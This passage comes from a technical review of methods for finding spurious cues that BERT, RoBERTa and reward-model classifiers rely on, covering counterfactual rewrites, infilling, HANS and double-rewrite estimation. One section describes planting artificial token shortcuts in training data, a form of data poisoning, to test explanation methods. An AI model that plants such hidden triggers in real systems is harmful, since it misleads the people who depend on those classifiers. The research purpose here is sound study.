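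Their first check on the classifiers used unedited pairs. For each cue, they took pairs that contained the cue but didn't have its usual label, and tested whether the classifier predicted that label more often on these pairs than on pairs without the cue. Both BERT and RoBERTa did so for all ten cues.

They then had GPT-4o rewrite pairs to remove each cue while keeping the label. A cue counted as used if the probability of its label fell by more than 3 percentage points on average, with p below 0.01. (The printed formula subtracts the edited text's probability from itself, which would always give zero. This must be a misprint for the edited probability minus the original one.)

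| Cue | Usual label | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | Average shift (points) | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| More than half the shorter sentence's words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words are over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.1 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
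| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
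| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

RoBERTa's average shift was smaller than 3 points for each of the three cues that only BERT used, although the check without edits had flagged those cues. A classifier can therefore predict a label too often when a cue is present without relying on the cue.

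Neither classifier passed the significance threshold of 0.01 for the cue with an odds ratio of 10.01. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this result is poor evidence for it because it leaves open whether either classifier uses the cue. With 27 pairs and shifts that varied this much, the average fall had to reach about 12.5 points to pass, and only two of the other nine cues had shifts that large. Ravuru and Srivastava put the test's chance of detecting an effect of the observed size at 34 percent, but that figure matches a threshold of 0.05. At the 0.01 threshold they used, the chance is about 15 percent.

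Every pair that matches this cue also matches the general negation cue, because "never", "none" and "no" are on both lists. GPT-4o normally tried to remove all the cues in a pair together, so BERT's reliance on negation alone could explain the fall of 7.4 points. It could also explain why "no" or "none" combined with "there" or "is" counted as a separate cue that BERT uses. The researchers admit that joint edits overstate the effect of single features. On online comments labelled for toxicity, they tried removing one cue while keeping the others, and one of ten cues then failed the test on BERT. They report no such test for MultiNLI.

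### How far the rewrites can be trusted

In the audit, the original label was still correct for 49 of the 50 edited toxic comments but only 45 of the 50 edited inference pairs. This matters because if a tenth of the edits turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, even a perfect classifier's probability of contradiction would fall by up to 10 points on average, which is more than the shifts for five of the six contradiction cues.

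Changed labels probably contributed less than this. The five failures were borderline cases, such as "never" softened to "rarely". RoBERTa is the more accurate classifier, so it should have responded to changed labels at least as strongly as BERT, but three of its shifts on the same edits were below 3 points. An analyst could settle this by having people label the pairs with the largest falls and excluding those whose label had changed.

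Both classifiers had also trained on the original texts with their correct labels, but not on the rewrites. This alone could make them more confident about the originals. Control edits to the same pairs would have measured the effect.

For the three cues about shared words, the rewrites may also have made the task harder. To leave at most two words in common, GPT-4o has to reword most of a hypothesis, and the classifier must then recognise synonyms it did not need to know before. The falls of 11 to 15 points may therefore partly measure how well BERT handles paraphrases.

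Rules that list exact words can also miss other ways of expressing the same cue. One published rewrite starts from a hypothesis that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" may take the pagoda form because "no one" knows the style. In the new version, the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". The program accepted this as a removal of negation because its list includes "can't" but not "cannot". The instructions to GPT-4o had forbidden such substitutes. A small shift in the classifier's output on such a pair would show only that it treats two forms of negation alike.

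### Controls with a known answer

As a check on the method, Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to sentiment, where they expected to find no spurious cues. Their search produced ten patterns of sentiment words for each of two review collections, SST-2 and IMDB, which has longer film reviews. After they excluded patterns too rare to test, five remained for SST-2 and eight for IMDB. BERT relied on none of these, with average shifts of 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB. They explain that the task measures sentiment words, so a correct test should not flag them.

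Alternatively, the edits may have made this result almost inevitable. They had to preserve each review's sentiment, so they left or added other praise, and the test would return zero whether or not the classifier relied on praise.

The toxicity results also count against the authors' explanation. Insults help make a comment toxic in roughly the way praise helps make a review positive, yet removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid" produced the largest shift, 67 points for BERT. If the method passed over words that the task itself measures, it should have passed over these too. Either BERT failed to recognise toxicity without the usual insults, or the edits made the comments less toxic. The audit covered only five edits for this cue, too few to tell which.

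A better control is a classifier that is known to use a particular cue. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, made such classifiers by planting cues in the training data. They took two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments, copied some examples, inserted artificial tokens at random positions and set the label according to the tokens. The altered copies made each collection 20 percent larger. They used three kinds of cue:

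- a single token, where one token means label 0 and another means label 1
- a token in context, which determines the label only if a further token is also present
- an ordered pair, where the same two tokens mean label 0 in one order and label 1 in the other

They then confirmed that the classifiers had learned the cues. On test texts in which only the planted tokens indicated the label, every BERT classifier trained on the data with planted tokens was at least 99.7 percent accurate, while those trained on the original data scored 50 percent, which is chance. On the ordinary test data, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so a standard evaluation would not have revealed the cues.

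Bastings and colleagues graded importance methods by how many of the planted tokens each one ranked at the top. Ranking tokens by the length of the gradient found at least 99 percent of them for BERT in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and cue, but only about half in most cases for an LSTM, an older kind of network. With its best settings, LIME found at least 98 percent of single-token cues in BERT but only 59 to 88 percent of two-token cues. A method that works on one classifier or a simple cue may therefore not work as well on others.

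They did not test infilling, but their cues would suit it unusually well. BERT was never trained on the artificial tokens, so it would not restore them, and their scores would not shrink as they do for predictable words. None of the three cues is redundant, whereas real reviews often contain several words of praise, any one of which might be enough for a positive prediction. A fair test of infilling would also plant ordinary words that are predictable from context, and pairs of words that each determine the label alone. It should include weaker cues too, because a planted token that always matches the label is easier to detect than a word like "not", which often appears with other labels.

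### Cues that the correct label depends on

To test for a necessary cue, an analyst can keep the cue and vary the label. HANS is a set of inference pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, but only half the pairs are entailments. Joshi and colleagues compared results on HANS with those on MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80 percent of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. The table gives accuracy on the pairs that are not entailments, which a classifier that equates shared words with entailment gets wrong.

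| Classifier | HANS | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.2% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa's problem with shared words appears serious on HANS but minor on MultiNLI. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to the constructions that HANS uses to change the label, such as the passive in "The senators were helped by the managers" or the adverb in "Probably the artists saw the authors". These constructions are rare in MultiNLI, so a classifier may simply not have learned how they work.

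Newer results for RoBERTa-base support this explanation. Ravuru and Srivastava report its accuracy on three types of HANS pair in which the premise does not entail the hypothesis. The model was right on 81 percent of pairs when the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise, 41 percent when it copies a complete clause or phrase, and 30 percent when it copies a run of consecutive words, as in "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". In all three types, every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so the amount of overlap can't explain the differences.

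Scores on such tests can also vary between training runs. BERT averaged 9.5 percent on the rearranged pairs over three runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. A result from one trained copy may therefore not hold for other copies trained the same way.

One remedy for a spurious cue is to balance the training data, so that the cue appears equally often with every label. Joshi and colleagues tested whether this keeps the cue from affecting a classifier's predictions. They divided MultiNLI examples into those with and without an added "!!" and gave each group equal numbers of the three labels. They then trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on both. Accuracy was about the same on both groups.

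They repeated the experiment with pairs that shared more than 80 percent or less than 20 percent of the hypothesis's words. This time, classifiers trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training. This is probably because the two groups require different knowledge. A classifier needs only a synonym to infer that a cold spell lasting "the whole week" also lasted "the entire week", but it needs a fact about the world to infer that a man who lives in northern Canada lives somewhere cold.

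Balancing the training data can therefore stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue, but it may not do so for a cue that affects the label or comes with different kinds of reasoning. If a classifier still responds to "not" after training on balanced data, that is no evidence that the balancing failed.

### Training on edited texts

Analysts can also add edited texts to the training data. Wang and Culotta did this by replacing words with antonyms and reversing the labels. To choose the words, they started with those that had large weights in a simple classifier. They then searched the data for pairs of sentences with opposite labels that were nearly identical except for one such word in each, such as "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film". Human annotators judged that 27 of the 32 words chosen for film reviews determined sentiment, as did 19 of the 23 chosen for book reviews.

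Comparing these matched sentences is like running a replacement test with existing sentences instead of infills. Both sentences are real and already labeled, which avoids the two main assumptions of infilling. But most sentences have no close match, so the method finds few words.

The table shows the simple classifier's accuracy after training on different data. "Revised" means test reviews that people edited to reverse the label.

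| Training data | Films, original | Films, revised | Books, original | Books, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 81.6% | 61.5% | 88.8% | 51.4% |
| Plus antonym edits, words chosen by program | 74.2% | 74.4% | 86.6% | 62.4% |
| Plus antonym edits, words chosen by people | 77.3% | 85.7% | 75.2% | 72.0% |
| Plus reviews revised by people | 81.8% | 86.9% | – | – |

Training on the antonym edits raised accuracy on revised reviews but lowered it on original ones, by as much as 13.6 points for books. Wang and Culotta attribute this loss to the classifier no longer using spurious cues that still work on the original test data. But training on reviews revised by people gave the best results on revised film reviews with no loss on the originals, so some of the loss probably comes from the quality of the automatic edits.

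A word's weight shows how much this classifier relies on it. Training on edited texts changed the weight of "free", a spurious sign of a bad book, from −1.41 to −0.92, which reduced the problem without removing it. The weight of "movie" went from −0.24 to 0.03. In these reviews, "movie" tends to appear with low ratings and "film" with high ones, so a classifier could well have learned to use both words. This gives some reason to doubt Kim and colleagues' assumption that both should get low scores.

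If a test has correctly identified a cue, training against it should help on texts where the cue misleads the classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT using their cues, and the best method raised its overall HANS accuracy from 52.4 to 65.0 percent. For toxic comments, accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 59.0 to 71.8 percent with the nine cues that had passed the stricter test, and to 70.7 percent with all ten. The last two results varied by 2 to 3 points between runs, so there is little sign that the stricter test improved the retraining.

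### Infills or rewrites

A rewrite can change several words at once, so it can remove cues that aren't tied to any one word, such as sentence length. It can also repair the grammar around a removed word, but it gives less control over what else changes.

*FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) compared rewrites by large language models with the BERT-based attack BAE. Both were meant to reverse a text's label with as few changes as possible. The rewrites in the table come from Llama3-8B, which received worked examples and a list of important words chosen by LIME. Perplexity is measured with GPT-2, and edit size is roughly the number of changed words divided by the length of the original.

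| Texts | Labels reversed | Perplexity | Edit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: originals | – | 310 | – |
| Film reviews: BERT infills | 47% | 367 | 0.09 |
| Film reviews: rewrites | 100% | 151 | 0.48 |
| News: originals | – | 96 | – |
| News: BERT infills | 19.5% | 168 | 0.12 |
| News: rewrites | 95.5% | 75 | 0.19 |

The rewrites reversed far more labels, but in the film reviews they changed five times as much text. They were also much more predictable than real reviews, so even though they are fluent, they may be unlike the human writing a classifier was trained on. Llama both wrote the rewrites and labeled them, so the near-perfect rates may only show that its labels were consistent with its own edits.

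*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) tested five methods on fine-tuned BERT classifiers. Rewrites by large language models were the most natural but often failed to change the classifier's prediction. Word-substitution methods, including one that takes its candidates from a masked language model, changed it more reliably. However, these methods used the classifier's gradients to find words that would change its prediction, while the large models had no information about the classifier.

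In a test for spurious cues, a rewrite that leaves the prediction unchanged may be the most useful result, though it is a failure for someone who wants to fool or explain the classifier. If people agree that the rewrite has reversed the correct label, the unchanged prediction is an error.

In *C2L*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues used BERT infills to find words that determine a label. When a word is hidden in the hypothesis of an inference pair, BERT can copy it from the premise. In their example, the premise is "a soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis says that some men are "[blank] a sport". BERT is likely to suggest "playing", and its suggestions vary little. To prevent this copying, Choi and colleagues hid the premise while BERT generated replacements, then restored it before running the classifier. This should make the infills more varied, although some may fit the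 premise less well.

Choi and colleagues called a word causal if the classifier's predictions for four infilled versions of the text split evenly between the labels. The procedure therefore measures what the classifier relies on, and it could label a spurious cue as causal. If replacing "Spielberg" changed half the predictions, his name would count as a cause of positive sentiment.

### Cancelling the errors of rewrites

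Language models often make changes that nobody asked for, such as correcting spelling. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting each text twice. They studied reward models, which are usually fine-tuned language models that score answers, and which developers use to train other language models. To measure the effect of a feature, GPT-4o first rewrites a text to remove it and then rewrites the result to put it back. For a text that originally had the feature,

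effect = score(feature removed, then restored) − score(feature removed)

The comparison excludes the original text. If GPT-4o corrects spelling in every rewrite, both remaining texts have correct spelling, so typing errors cannot explain the difference between their scores.

They tested this on a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review begins with a vowel, and added typing errors only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the spelling, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o restored the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of zero. Across all the reviews, the estimate from one rewrite moved further from zero as the number of errors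 grew, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to zero.

In a second experiment, Reber and colleagues measured the effect of review length on a small sentiment classifier. They selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. A simple comparison of long and short reviews showed a growing effect of length, although the classifier had not changed. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the estimate from the single-rewrite method drifted slightly as the correlation grew.

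Their proof that the errors cancel on average assumes that unrequested changes are equally likely in both directions, and that these changes raise or lower the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Either assumption could fail for negation. A model that has to express a contradiction without "not" may write an awkward sentence, while adding "not" back is easy, so the errors would differ. The authors present the assumptions as enough to guarantee a correct average, and leave open whether the method can work without them.

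The method could improve tests like Ravuru and Srivastava's. Removing negation from an inference pair and then restoring it would give two new texts to compare, neither of which the classifier had trained on. The method would not correct for rewrites that change the label. It also doubles the number of rewrites, though Reber and colleagues paid only about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice.

When they applied the method to several leading reward models, they found much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than simple comparisons of answers with and without each feature had shown, and a larger effect of sentiment. They suggest that the well-known preference of reward models for long answers may be mainly an artefact of how people measured it. One of the models had been designed to correct several biases in another, including a bias towards length, but its improvement on length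 was smaller than it first appeared.

The same steps work for a general-purpose language model that classifies texts or judges answers, because they require only the model's outputs. Such a model may give different answers to the same text, so the analyst should run it several times on each version or use its probabilities. A different model should write the edits and check their labels, because the model being tested can't independently check its own edits.

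Human preference data can suggest which cues to test. Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers, and found that in one part the odds of rejection were 6.4 times as high for answers over 300 words. In the safety part, the odds of being preferred were 161 times as high for answers that refused a request for personal information. They did not test whether any model relies on these patterns. Refusing may also be the correct response to many of those requests, in which case a good judge should take it into account.
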